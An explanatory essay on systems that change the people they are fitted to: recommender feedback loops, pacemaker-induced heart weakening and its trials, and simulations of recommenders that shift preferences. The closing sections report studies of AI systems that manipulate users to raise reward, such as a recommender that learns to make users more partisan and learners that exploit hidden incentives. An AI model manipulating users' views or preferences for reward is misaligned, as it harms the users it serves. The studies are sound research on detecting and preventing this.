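# Personalizing to a target that the system itself is changing

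## How a system can change the user it is fitted to

Personalization means fitting a machine's behavior to one person. A music service builds playlists from what a listener has already played, a tutoring program picks the next exercise from a pupil's past answers, and some pacemakers time their pulses by the heartbeat they sense. These outputs also change the person. Listeners come to like songs they hear often, pupils learn from the exercises, and a heart can weaken under long pacing. After a while, the system is fitting itself to traits it has partly caused, although engineers usually treat the person as fixed and expect better measurement to give a better fit.

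When a system can change what its user likes, signs of success become harder to interpret. Suppose a listener skips far fewer songs in June than she did in January. The service may have learned her taste, her taste may have moved toward the songs the service kept playing, or both. The skip rate alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### The loop

The system observes something about the person and picks an action, which changes the person slightly. It then observes again, refits, and picks its next action for the changed person. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop in recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, products or posts a platform shows. Users' choices become training data, the trained recommender influences their next choices, and those choices enter the next round of training.

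The *user state* is whatever in the person the system fits itself to, such as a heart's condition, a taste, a skill or a habit. The *policy* is the rule the system uses to choose its next action from what it has seen so far. The *target* is the user state or outcome that the system tries to match or improve. For a recommender the target is usually the user's current taste, while for a tutor it is a skill the pupil does not have yet.

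*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop as two linked sets of equations. The user has an internal state, a rule for how the system's output changes that state, and a rule for what the user visibly does. The system has the same three parts, and each side's output is the other side's input. A small example in the paper models boredom. A viewer's attention span halves at every step and then grows by the quality of the video just shown, while watch time equals quality multiplied by attention. If quality stays at 1, attention and watch time both settle at 2. If quality stays at 0.5, attention settles at 1 and watch time at 0.5. Halving the quality cuts watch time to a quarter because the viewer gets a worse video and also brings less attention to it. A platform would therefore be wrong to treat watch time as a measure of the current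 video alone, since it also depends on how earlier videos affected the viewer's attention.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) models a single chatbot conversation in which only the opening prompt is independent of the model's replies, and every later prompt depends partly on them. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), both the user and the chatbot change over weeks of use, as the user learns which phrasings get useful answers and the chatbot adapts to the phrasings the user accepts.

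A feedback loop can also go wrong when the user's preferences stay the same, though cases where they change are harder. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) models a loop in which recommendations affect what a user rates, the ratings shape the system's estimate of her preferences, and the estimate determines the next recommendations. Her true preferences stay constant, so only the estimate can drift. A lasting change in a feed may also come entirely from a change in the system's estimate. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a recommender that underrates a user's interest in some category, rarely shows it, and so collects little evidence that would correct the mistake. A temporary boost to the category supplies that evidence, and the feed stays different after the boost ends because the system has learned more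 about the user's interest.

### Natural drift, induced drift and the baseline

People change even without a system's influence. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence of this from psychology and economics: adolescents give extra weight to novelty and peer approval, older adults give extra weight to close relationships, and hunger makes almost anyone more impatient. People also often come to value an option more after choosing it. *Natural drift* is the change in the user state that would have happened without the system. *Induced drift* is the difference between the user state under the system and the user state under a stated *baseline*, the alternative against which one measures influence.

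How much a system changes its user depends on the baseline used for comparison, so the baseline has to be stated. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, followed people who used language models repeatedly and found that several changes over time came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalization, although personalized models did alter how people sought advice and shared information. The exposure effects count as induced drift if the baseline is having no chatbot, but they largely drop out if it is an unpersonalized chatbot.

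In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would ideally compare a user with the person she would become if she could see and digest all existing content. Because no one can collect data on such a person, they instead use the changes that occur under a recommender that shows items at random, which they call natural preference shifts.

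Two measures of success can differ once a system changes its user. *Fit* is how well the system's actions suit a user state specified independently of the system's influence. *Realized match* is the score the user gives the system in whatever state she is in when she judges it. Clicks and watch time track realized match. Carroll and colleagues observe that these engagement measures neither reward nor penalize a change in preferences, so a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, provided she stayed engaged.

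### A taste that moves toward what it meets

Let a listener's taste u be a number between 0 and 1, with acoustic music at 0 and electronic music at 1. She starts at 0.3. At every step the service plays one item v, and her taste moves a fifth of the way toward it:

u(next) = u + 0.2 × (v − u)

The rule comes from *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), where Curmei, Haupt and colleagues use it to model the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more the more often one encounters them. In one experiment they cite, each additional viewing of a made-up product raised its attractiveness rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. They present the rule as a psychologically plausible simplification and do not claim that it fits data from real platforms.

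Suppose the service has no information about her and plays an item at 0.9 every time. The realized match is 1 minus the distance between the item and her taste. That distance starts at 0.6 and shrinks by a fifth at each step, so after t steps the match is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8^t.

| Steps | Taste | Realized match | Match judged by the original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
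| 10 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The policy used no information about the listener, though an engineer who saw only the realized match would conclude that the service had learned her taste. If the service had instead measured her taste and played 0.3 from the start, the rule would have left her taste unchanged, and the realized match would have been 1.00 throughout. After twenty steps, the two services differ by less than 0.01 on realized match, but by 0.60 when the match is measured against her original taste.

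Her original taste may be an unfair baseline, since it might have changed without the service. If it would have drifted to 0.5 on its own by step 20, an item at 0.9 scores 0.60 against that new baseline. Of the rise in realized match from 0.40 to 0.99, 0.20 would then have happened through natural drift, and the service produced the other 0.39 by changing her taste.

Suppose the exposure rule is the only thing that moves her taste. With no service she stays at 0.3, and measured against that baseline the induced drift after twenty steps is 0.59. A random service that played items spread evenly between 0 and 1 would pull her to about 0.5 on average, and measured against that service the induced drift is only 0.39. In this example, the shift from 0.3 to about 0.5, which Carroll and colleagues would label natural, is therefore an effect of what the random service plays. The random baseline is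 still useful because it isolates what the choice of items adds to the effect of listening.

### Two users with the same log

A second listener also starts at 0.3, but her taste will move to 0.9 whatever she hears. Curmei and colleagues also have an equation for this case, based on hedonic adaptation, the return of a person's feelings to a personal resting level. At each step, her taste moves a fixed fraction of the way toward that level, and the item played has no effect. If the level is 0.9, the fraction is a fifth, and the service plays her an item at 0.9 every time, her taste passes through 0.70, 0.84 and 0.89 at the same steps as the first listener's.

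The two logs now match in every item and rating. Yet the induced drift, measured against no service, is 0.59 for the first listener and zero for the second, whose taste the service came to suit well but did not shape. Neither a longer log nor a perfect measure of taste would show what would have happened if the service had played something else. Five plays of 0.1 at the start would have left the first listener at 0.17 and the second at 0.70, but finding that out requires an experiment that changes what the service plays.

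Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, proved a similar theorem about bias. Their users choose repeatedly among options with unknown success rates and learn from the results they perceive. Someone who mistakes half of all failures for successes, choosing between options that succeed 20 and 60 percent of the time, will behave like someone who perceives results accurately and whose options succeed 60 and 80 percent of the time. If both start with the same beliefs and use the same rule for choosing, they are equally likely to produce any given sequence of choices, however long. No method that uses only their choices can tell them apart better than a coin toss. The theorem concerns misperception rather than changing tastes, so it is only an analogy here, but it shows that collecting more data of the same kind may not help.

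Real records are usually less complete than these idealized ones. Pedreschi and colleagues complain that available data typically include users' choices but not the recommendations that preceded them, and that outsiders do not know how often platforms retrain. Researchers also test recommenders on data that the recommender has already shaped, a problem that *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017) calls algorithmic confounding.

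*Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) offers some evidence to the contrary. It reports that a single snapshot of a whole platform's ratings can be enough to tell which ratings followed a recommendation and which expressed an intrinsic preference. The method uses data from many users at once and relies on explicit assumptions about the feedback process, which take the place of an experiment's comparison group. It is also unclear whether a preference that recommendations had changed would count as recommended or intrinsic.

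Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, attribute the problem to causation that runs both ways. Preferences shape behavior, but behavior often comes first and gives rise to new preferences. A system that infers preferences from behavior, and whose suggestions change behavior, is therefore altering the preferences it infers. In a talk the same year, *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) concluded that it becomes impossible to know whether a system is doing a really good job or has changed its users until it does. A companion paper, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), lists three possibilities: the system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that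 raise its score. The claim of impossibility holds for a single user's log, but it is too strong when similar users can be compared under different policies.

### Side effect, incentive and purpose

Systems change people for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Sometimes the change is a side effect that does not serve the system's objective. The service that always plays 0.9 has no objective, yet it still moves its listener by 0.59. Carroll and colleagues point out that even recommenders built only to satisfy current desires can influence users in systematically undesirable ways. Removing the incentive to change people is therefore not enough to stop a system from changing them.

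In other systems the objective rewards the drift. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. They worry that algorithms will use such changes to improve their performance. A system has this incentive when some tastes earn it more reward than others, perhaps because the platform has more content for them. The incentive also depends on the *horizon*, which is how far ahead the system counts reward when it chooses an action.

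Suppose that items at 0.9 earn the service two points per unit of match with the listener's taste, and items at 0.3 earn one. A service that looks one step ahead will play an item at 0.3, which earns 1 point, over one at 0.9, which earns 0.8. But the listener's taste moves toward what is played, so playing 0.9 throughout earns more over three steps (3.07 points against 3.00) and much more over twenty (34 against 20). A service that maximizes points over enough steps will therefore change the listener's taste, even if nobody programmed it to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such incentives formally. It gives the example of an assistant trained to maximize a woman's future satisfaction, which does better by soothing her worries about her health than by reminding her to eat well.

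Some systems are meant to change people. A tutor has failed if its pupil's skill doesn't improve, even if the exercises suited the pupil's level. Kanwal and Tran note that institutions have long shaped preferences on purpose, for example through moral education and campaigns against smoking.

### Judging the change

A figure for induced drift, such as the 0.59 above, doesn't show whether the change is bad for the user. If the scale measured a pupil's chance of solving a fractions problem, the same drift would be welcome. Preventing change is not a safe default either. Carroll and colleagues (2022) reject a system that actively works to keep preferences static, which would result from penalizing every departure from the user's starting point.

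In an example from Ashton and Franklin, one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. If a recommender got him to like them, it would have caused the change, and he would be glad of it. They conclude that "causal analysis alone won't cut it", and that a designer also has to learn people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation, because people also care how a change comes about. Someone may accept a taste she acquired by study but reject the same taste if it came from prompting she could not notice.

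The system could also change these standards. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender required to respect a user's meta-preferences could change those first, and would then have the user's approval for changing their other preferences. They leave open how easy that would be.

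## Pacemakers and pacing-induced cardiomyopathy

A pacemaker can change the heart it paces without changing the patient's preferences, which makes it a simpler case than a recommender. Cardiologists can also measure the change with a separate instrument, and they have compared ways of pacing in randomized trials since the early 2000s.

Doctors implant pacemakers to relieve the symptoms of a slow heartbeat and to protect patients when a severe block in the heart's wiring could become complete. *Pacemaker Therapy* (Karnovsky, 2026) explains that pacing also helps the two lower chambers contract together in some patients with heart failure and improves their survival. For a slow heartbeat caused by a block, pacing is the only available treatment and can be lifesaving, according to *Permanent LEft ventricular septAl Pacing vs. right ventricular pacing* (Rijks, van Koll and colleagues, 2026),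 the design paper for the LEAP trial.

### What the device senses and what doctors set

The electrical signal for a natural heartbeat starts in the upper chambers, the atria, and passes through a relay to the lower chambers, the ventricles. There it travels along fast-conducting fibers, first the His bundle and then its left and right branches, and reaches both ventricles almost simultaneously. In atrioventricular block, the signal from the atria arrives late or not at all. A pacemaker detects each natural beat through its leads, thin wires fixed in the heart. If no beat comes within a programmed interval, it sends a small electrical pulse that makes the muscle contract.

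Doctors adjust several settings for each patient, including the lowest heart rate the device will allow, the mode (which chambers it senses and paces), and the delay between a beat in the atria and a pulse to the ventricles. In some devices the rate also rises with physical activity. *Protection of Cardiac Function With Left Bundle Branch Pacing*, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registration of the OptimPacing trial, gives typical values of at least 60 beats a minute, with a delay of 150 milliseconds after a paced atrial beat and 120 after a natural one.

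The delay affects how much pacing a patient gets. Suppose a patient's own signal takes 180 milliseconds to reach the ventricles. With a delay of 150 milliseconds, the device paces every beat, although the heart would have beaten unaided 30 milliseconds later. With a delay of 220 milliseconds, the device paces none, and the heart rate is the same.

### How pacing can weaken the heart

For decades doctors have placed the ventricular lead in the right ventricle, which is easy to reach and holds the lead firmly. A pulse there usually starts outside the fast fibers and spreads slowly from one muscle cell to the next. Kim and Park (2024), in *New Insights into Pacing Induced Cardiomyopathy*, describe what is thought to happen next. Muscle near the lead contracts first and stretches the far wall of the left ventricle, which has not yet received the signal. That wall then contracts late, the muscle's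 workload becomes uneven, and the heart pumps less efficiently.

Over months or years, the uneven load can alter the muscle's metabolism and blood flow and change the size and structure of the left ventricle, a process called remodeling. Some patients with congenital block developed scar tissue after long-term pacing. The *ejection fraction*, the share of the left ventricle's blood pumped out with each beat, may then fall. Doctors call this disease of the heart muscle pacing-induced cardiomyopathy. Kim and Park caution that researchers do not fully understand the mechanism, although they can detect changes in ejection fraction within hours after pacing begins.

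Most patients do not develop the disease. *Cardiomyopathy Induced by Artificial Cardiac Pacing* notes that the majority stay stable for years with a good quality of life, and nobody can yet predict reliably whose heart will weaken.

### Three definitions, three rates of disease

Estimates of how often pacing causes cardiomyopathy depend heavily on the definition. Kaye and colleagues, whose work Kim and Park review, applied three definitions to the same patients over 3.4 years. The table shows the share of patients who met each definition and how each would classify two hypothetical hearts.

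| Fall in ejection fraction that counts as disease | Patients affected | Heart falling from 62% to 51% | Heart falling from 48% to 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| To 40% or less, or by at least 5 points if it began below 50% | 9.3% | No | Yes |
| To 40% or less, or by at least 10 points if it began below 50% | 5.9% | No | No |
| By at least 10 points from any starting value | 39.0% | Yes | No |

The guideline that Kim and Park cite defines pacing-induced cardiomyopathy as a fall in ejection fraction of at least 10 points from a starting value above 50 percent, with more than 20 percent of beats paced and no other definite cause. Some studies also count new symptoms of heart failure or, as *Advanced Cardiac Imaging for Risk Prediction of Pacing-Induced Cardiomyopathy* reports, the need for a more advanced pacemaker. Kim and Park put the overall incidence at about 10 to 20 percent within three to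 four years.

A strict ejection fraction cutoff can miss harm from pacing. PACE, an older trial, randomized 177 patients with normal hearts to either right ventricular pacing or biventricular pacing, which stimulates both ventricles. Average ejection fraction began at 61.7 percent. After a year it was 54.8 percent with right ventricular pacing and 62.2 percent with biventricular pacing. The 54.8 percent average is still in the normal range, yet over an average of 4.8 years, 23.9 percent of the right ventricular group went to hospital with heart failure, against 14.6 percent of the biventricular group.

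Doctors must rule out other causes to make the diagnosis, but this is hard because they can't separate induced drift from natural drift using one patient's record, just as an analyst can't using one listener's log. When they make the diagnosis, they attribute the whole fall in heart function to the pacemaker, though part of it may come from age or an underlying disease.

### A pacemaker can work perfectly while the heart worsens

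A pacemaker's own records contain little sign of this damage. Clinics in the LEAP trial check each device one, six and twelve months after implantation, and every six months after that. They record how well the leads sense natural beats, the leads' electrical resistance, the share of ventricular beats the device paces, and the threshold, which is the smallest pulse that reliably triggers a contraction (*capture*). None of these measurements gives the ejection fraction, which requires a scan. LEAP schedules an ultrasound scan of the heart only before implantation and one year later.

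Shroff, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Left bundle branch area pacing vs right ventricular pacing*, measured both device performance and heart function in the PACE-HF trial. After a year, the average threshold was 0.9 volts with both kinds of pacing. Thresholds had stayed stable, and no patient needed a lead repositioned, so an engineer who looked only at rate and capture would have rated the devices equally good. But the average ejection fraction was 48 percent with right ventricular pacing and 57 percent with left bundle branch area pacing.

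Ejection fraction is useful here because it is an *outside criterion*, a measure of success that the system neither optimizes nor produces. Rate and capture are more like a music service's skip rate, since they show only that the device is doing its immediate job. The share of paced beats can at least give a doctor reason to order a scan.

The comparison with a music service is limited because the listener's changing taste raised the service's score, while a weakening heart doesn't change the pacemaker's score. An ordinary pacemaker also doesn't learn that a weaker heart would be easier to pace, and its programming doesn't reward the weakening. The damage is a side effect that the device doesn't measure, so it need not change what the device does next.

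### Sicker hearts often need more pacing

Several studies have looked for harm by comparing patients whose devices pace often with patients whose devices pace rarely, and found a strong association between frequent pacing and heart failure. In the MOST trial, according to Kim and Park, patients with more than 40 percent of their beats paced were hospitalized for heart failure almost two and a half times as often as patients with fewer. In the MADIT II trial, patients with more than half of their beats paced had nearly twice the risk of new or worsening heart failure.

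These comparisons are confounded because the condition of the heart affects both the amount of pacing and the risk of heart failure. Suppose pacing did no harm. A hundred patients have mild conduction disease, their devices pace a tenth of their beats, and 5 of them develop heart failure. Another hundred have extensive scarring that both blocks the signal and weakens the muscle. Their devices pace nine-tenths of their beats, and 15 develop heart failure. Heart failure would still be three times as common among the heavily paced patients.

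Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing similar patients. According to *Cardiopulmonary Exercise Testing in Patients with Cardiac Pacemakers*, the MOST analysis covered people whose ventricles had a normal electrical pattern before implantation. This rules out some of the worst conduction disease, but patients can still differ in ways nobody measured. A similar problem affects the QRS duration, which is the time the electrical signal takes to spread through the ventricles. Kim and Park warn that although a long QRS duration during pacing predicts cardiomyopathy, it may reflect muscle that was already diseased.

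Randomization addresses this confounding because chance, rather than the patient's heart, determines the kind of pacing. Scarring, age and unmeasured illness are then distributed about equally between the groups, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the pacing. The trial has to compare patients by assigned group, because regrouping them by how many beats the device actually paced would bring the confounding back.

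### DAVID: pacing people who did not need it

The clearest baseline for measuring induced drift is a heart without pacing, but doctors can't ethically withhold pacing from people who need it to live. The DAVID trial avoided this problem by enrolling 506 patients with weak hearts who needed a defibrillator, which stops dangerous fast rhythms, but not a pacemaker (*Dual-chamber pacing or ventricular backup pacing in patients with an implantable defibrillator*, 2002). All received the same kind of defibrillator, which could also pace.

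The trial randomized only the programming of the device. In the backup group, the device paced the ventricle only when the heart rate fell below 40 beats a minute, so it paced very little. In the other group, it kept the rate at 70 or more and could pace both the atrium and the ventricle. After a year, 83.9 percent of the backup group were alive and had not been hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 73.3 percent of the group with more pacing. The hazard ratio, which compares the groups' rates of death or hospitalization for heart failure over time, was 1.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.06 to 2.44.

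Kim and Park also cite a comparison of DAVID patients by their share of paced beats. Within 18 months, more than 30 percent of patients paced in the right ventricle for over 40 percent of beats had died or been hospitalized with heart failure, compared with less than 10 percent of patients with less pacing. This gap is much larger than the one between the randomized groups. Confounding could explain part of the excess, but the two comparisons also differ in length of follow-up and in the amounts of pacing compared.

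The American College of Cardiology's *Dual Chamber and VVI Implantable Defibrillator (DAVID) Trial* lists three explanations that the investigators proposed for the harm: the faster heart rate, the shorter delay between chambers, and the unnatural activation from the right ventricle. The trial randomized all three together, so it does not show that the position of the lead caused the harm. Its safety board also stopped it early, after a median follow-up of 8.4 months, and trials stopped early for a difference tend to overstate it. DAVID is strong evidence that unneeded pacing under this program can harm weak hearts, but it provides less evidence about stronger hearts that need pacing.

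### BioPace: little difference in death or hospitalization

For patients who need frequent pacing, researchers have to compare one kind of pacing with another. *Biventricular vs. right ventricular pacing devices* (2025) reports the BioPace trial, the largest such comparison described here. Researchers randomly assigned 1,810 patients, most with normal ejection fractions, to a biventricular device (902 patients) or a right ventricular one (908) and followed them for an average of 68.8 months.

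In the biventricular group, 346 patients (38 percent) died or were hospitalized for heart failure, compared with 363 (40 percent) in the right ventricular group. The hazard ratio was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.02), so the data are compatible with effects from a 24 percent reduction in risk to a 2 percent increase. About 34 percent died in each group. The investigators concluded that right ventricular pacing may be less harmful for such patients than doctors often suggest.

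An earlier trial, BLOCK HF, did favor biventricular pacing. Its patients had ejection fractions below 50 percent, and its main outcome included enlargement of the left ventricle as well as death and urgent treatment for heart failure. Both differences could help explain the conflicting results.

### PACE-HF: pacing through the heart's own wiring

Biventricular pacing makes both sides contract, but the pulses still start at unnatural sites. In left bundle branch pacing, a doctor instead screws the lead through the wall between the ventricles so that it stimulates the fast fibers on the left. Doctors often call this "left bundle branch area pacing" because the lead sometimes stimulates only nearby muscle.

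Shroff and colleagues randomized 120 patients with ejection fractions above 40 percent to left bundle pacing or right ventricular pacing. Besides the difference in ejection fraction, 5 percent of the left bundle group and 20 percent of the right ventricular group were hospitalized for heart failure, or about 3 and 12 people. The trial took place at one center, and patients and staff knew who had received which method. Hospitalization included short emergency visits for intravenous diuretics, and knowing the method could have influenced decisions about that treatment. The specialist who read the scans did not know the assignments, so the ejection fraction result is more reliable.

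The two groups began with nearly equal ejection fractions. Over the year, the right ventricular group lost 2.7 points and the left bundle group gained 5.7, so two-thirds of the 8.4-point gap came from improvement in the left bundle group. In an exploratory analysis of patients who started above 50 percent, most of the gap came from decline, with the right ventricular group losing 4.0 points and the left bundle group gaining 1.4. Because the trial had no unpaced group, it can't show how much either group's ejection fraction would have changed without pacing.

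PACE-HF also weakens the idea that the number of paced beats matters by itself. The left bundle group had a higher share of paced beats, 81 percent against 70 percent, and still had stronger hearts. The path the pacing signal takes seems to matter more.

### OptimPacing: a large difference in a mixed outcome

OptimPacing tested left bundle branch pacing on a larger scale, and its investigators presented the results in November 2026. According to Zhu (2026), in the Xinhua news report *研究证实左束支起搏可降低心脏不良事件风险*, the trial enrolled 685 patients with atrioventricular block at 17 centers in China, Poland, Britain and the United States, and followed them for an average of 35.1 months. By four years, 8.5 percent of the left bundle group had died, been hospitalized for heart failure or developed pacing-induced cardiomyopathy, against 19.2 percent of the right ventricular group. Left bundle branch pacing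 reduced the risk by 59 percent. Buzby (2026), in *Left bundle branch pacing superior to right ventricular pacing for atrioventricular block*, reports that the researchers argue the method should be a first choice for patients who need a lot of ventricular pacing.

The result combines three very different events, so a fall in ejection fraction that the patient has not noticed can count as much as a death. Zou Jiangang, one of the trial's leaders, told Zhu that the method improves patients' clinical outcomes and not just their electrocardiograms. The combined result doesn't establish that by itself, because fewer cases of cardiomyopathy could account for most of the difference even if deaths and hospitalizations changed little.

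Whether that happened in OptimPacing is unconfirmed because Zhu gives no separate figures for the three events, but similar trials make it plausible. The American College of Cardiology's *LBBP-FAVOUR* (2026) reports that fewer cases of cardiomyopathy accounted for most of the benefit in a 160-patient comparison of the same two methods. Rijks and colleagues describe two other small randomized trials that found less weakening with conduction system pacing but no difference in deaths or heart failure hospitalizations. PACE-HF did find fewer hospitalizations, but that finding is based on about 15 patients.

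According to Zhu, OptimPacing was also open label, meaning that people in the trial knew which treatment each patient had received, but the registration lists it as double blind. If Zhu is right, doctors' expectations could have affected decisions to admit patients or look for cardiomyopathy, though not the count of deaths. The registration provides for a central laboratory to analyze the heart scans, which limits bias in the readings.

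### Why the two large trials may disagree

BioPace and OptimPacing tested different alternatives to right ventricular pacing. According to OptimPacing's registration, biventricular pacing can itself cause uneven contraction in hearts whose signal normally spreads quickly, and most BioPace patients had such hearts. If so, BioPace compared two unnatural patterns of activation, and only OptimPacing tested a nearly natural one.

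The choice of outcome may matter as much. The outcome in BioPace included only death and heart failure hospitalization. About a third of the patients with each device died. Their median age was 73.5, so many of the deaths probably had nothing to do with pacing, and such deaths make a modest benefit harder to detect. The outcome in OptimPacing also included cardiomyopathy, which the new method is most directly meant to prevent.

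OptimPacing's rate of death or hospitalization alone would be the most informative figure. If that rate fell substantially, the pacing method would be the better explanation for the disagreement, but if it barely changed, the choice of outcome would be the better one.

The LEAP trial should provide a further test by randomizing 470 patients to left bundle area or right ventricular pacing. Its main outcome after one year combines death, heart failure hospitalization and a fall in ejection fraction of more than 10 points to below 50 percent. Rijks and colleagues expect the fall in ejection fraction to account for about half of the events or more. They included it because a trial that counted only deaths and hospitalizations would need many more patients and years. They will also report those two outcomes separately.

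### Avoiding unneeded pacing

If a patient's own signal still gets through, the simplest remedy is to change the pacemaker's settings. *Optimising pacemaker therapy and medical therapy in pacemaker patients for heart failure* describes 66 patients whom doctors checked for unnecessary pacing. Where they found it, they lowered the minimum rate to 50 beats a minute by day and 40 at night, and turned off the feature that raises the rate with activity. Some patients also got longer pacing delays or a device with an algorithm that avoids ventricular pacing. All but two patients tolerated the changes.

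Evidence that such changes help patients is weaker than the theory suggests. Kim and Park cite a pooled analysis of 4,119 patients in which these algorithms significantly reduced right ventricular pacing but made no clear difference in deaths, heart failure hospitalizations or atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm. One possible reason is that many of these patients had hearts strong enough to tolerate the extra pacing. DAVID's patients, by contrast, had an average ejection fraction of about 27 percent. In complete block, longer delays don't reduce pacing, because no natural signal reaches the ventricles.

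Moving the lead to another part of the right ventricle has not helped in trials either. Pacing the His bundle gives a more natural contraction, but even experienced doctors succeed in only 80 to 85 percent of attempts, and it often needs stronger pulses, which drain the battery. In a large European registry, left bundle area pacing succeeded in 92.4 percent of patients. Complications occurred in 8.3 percent, and in 3.6 percent the lead pierced through into the left ventricle.

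### What recovery after an upgrade shows

When a heart has already weakened, doctors can switch from right ventricular pacing to biventricular or conduction system pacing. This switch resembles a washout, a period after a system is removed or equalized when people can see which of its effects persist. Unlike a washout that removes the system, the switch continues pacing by another route.

In one review of patient records, ejection fraction rose by more than 5 percentage points in 86 percent of patients after an upgrade to biventricular pacing, and the average rose from 29 to 45 percent. The review had no comparison group. Doctors tend to upgrade patients when their measurements are at their worst, and some would have improved anyway through medication or ordinary variation.

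A randomized trial described by Kim and Park removes much of that doubt. Its 360 patients had heart failure, ejection fractions of 35 percent or less, and devices that paced at least a fifth of their beats. Some received a defibrillator with biventricular pacing, and the others received a defibrillator alone. Over about a year, 32.4 percent of the biventricular pacing group died, were hospitalized for heart failure, or had less than a 15 percent reduction in left ventricular volume, compared with 78.9 percent of the defibrillator-only group. The biventricular pacing group also had a lower combined rate of death and hospitalization, and its ejection fraction ended almost 10 points higher.

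The trial shows that changing the pattern of activation can strengthen these hearts. It is weaker evidence that pacing started their decline, because biventricular pacing also helps some heart failure patients whose uneven contraction has another cause. Recovery is also often incomplete. An ejection fraction of 45 percent after an upgrade is still below normal, and the shortfall could reflect lasting damage from pacing or a disease that would have weakened the heart even without pacing.

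## Simulated recommender systems that shift preferences

A recommender system can get more engagement when its users' preferences change, because some preferences lead to more engagement than others. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have built simulations to find out when a learning algorithm learns to shift preferences and whether designers can prevent it.

Researchers can observe a simulated user's taste directly and rerun the same user under a different policy, which they can't do with a real person. But they also have to write the rule for how the user's taste changes. A simulation can therefore show that an algorithm will exploit a weakness in its users if they have one. Researchers need experiments on real feeds to find out whether real users have that weakness.

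### Incentives that appear when the training method changes

The obvious safeguard is a myopic recommender, which counts only the reward from its current recommendation and so has no incentive to change a user's preferences. Krueger and colleagues showed that designers can lose this safeguard by accident. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could raise its score by exploiting it but behaves as if the incentive did not exist.

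One of their tests for hidden incentives is a game in which a program cooperates or defects each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the program's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −0.5. A program trained to maximize only its current-round score should still defect every time, and it passes the test if it does.

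With ordinary training, the programs passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With this addition, the programs often cooperated. Each was still trained only on its current reward, but those that had just cooperated were receiving the bonus when the scores were compared, so the selection favored them. A company that ran several myopic recommenders for a month each and kept the one with the most engagement would be selecting in a similar way.

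A program can also fail without any selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards, kept cooperating in three of five runs even though it was set to ignore future rewards. Because it tended to repeat its last move, it was often cooperating when it received the bonus from earlier cooperation, and it credited that bonus to the current move instead of the earlier one.

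Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment after each step, so that another learner collects the bonus. For a recommender, this would mean rotating the learners among separate groups of users. Swapping cut cooperation to nearly the ordinary level in most versions of the game. With ten learners and selection after every step, however, the learners still cooperated up to a fifth of the time.

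Swapping did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news service, in which showing users a topic increased their interest in it and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly, which suggests that better systems find the incentive more easily.

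The audience changed too, and after a few hundred steps a single type of user typically made up nearly all of it. A music service's average skip rate could similarly fall because the listeners it served badly had left, even if the service learned nothing about the remaining listeners and their tastes didn't change.

### User tampering

In the news simulation, users' interests shifted under every recommender, and the training method affected how fast. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) looks for a recommender that plans such shifts. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total reward over many steps. The paper uses "user tampering" to mean that such a system manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy for maximizing long-term engagement.

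They distinguish the opportunity to tamper from the act. Tampering is *learnable* if recommendations can change a user's hidden interests in a way that raises the system's expected reward. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make through the same training if recommendations could not affect interests. Like the definition of induced drift, this one requires a comparison with something that did not happen, which a simulation can supply.

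Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two types. Each right-wing article she sees raises her chance of clicking left-wing ones, up to 75 percent. In the same way, left-wing articles make right-wing users more likely to click right-wing ones. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect on research finding that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more partisan.

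Suppose each right-wing article multiplies her chance of clicking left-wing ones by 1.1. A recommender that shows her 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. If it starts with seven right-wing articles instead, it gets only 0.7 clicks from them on average, but they make her more partisan, raising her chance of clicking left-wing articles to the limit. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then get about 17 clicks, so the total rises by almost half.

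The trained system learned this strategy. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their leanings, mostly showed right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It left centrists alone, since nothing it showed could change them. The same three phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

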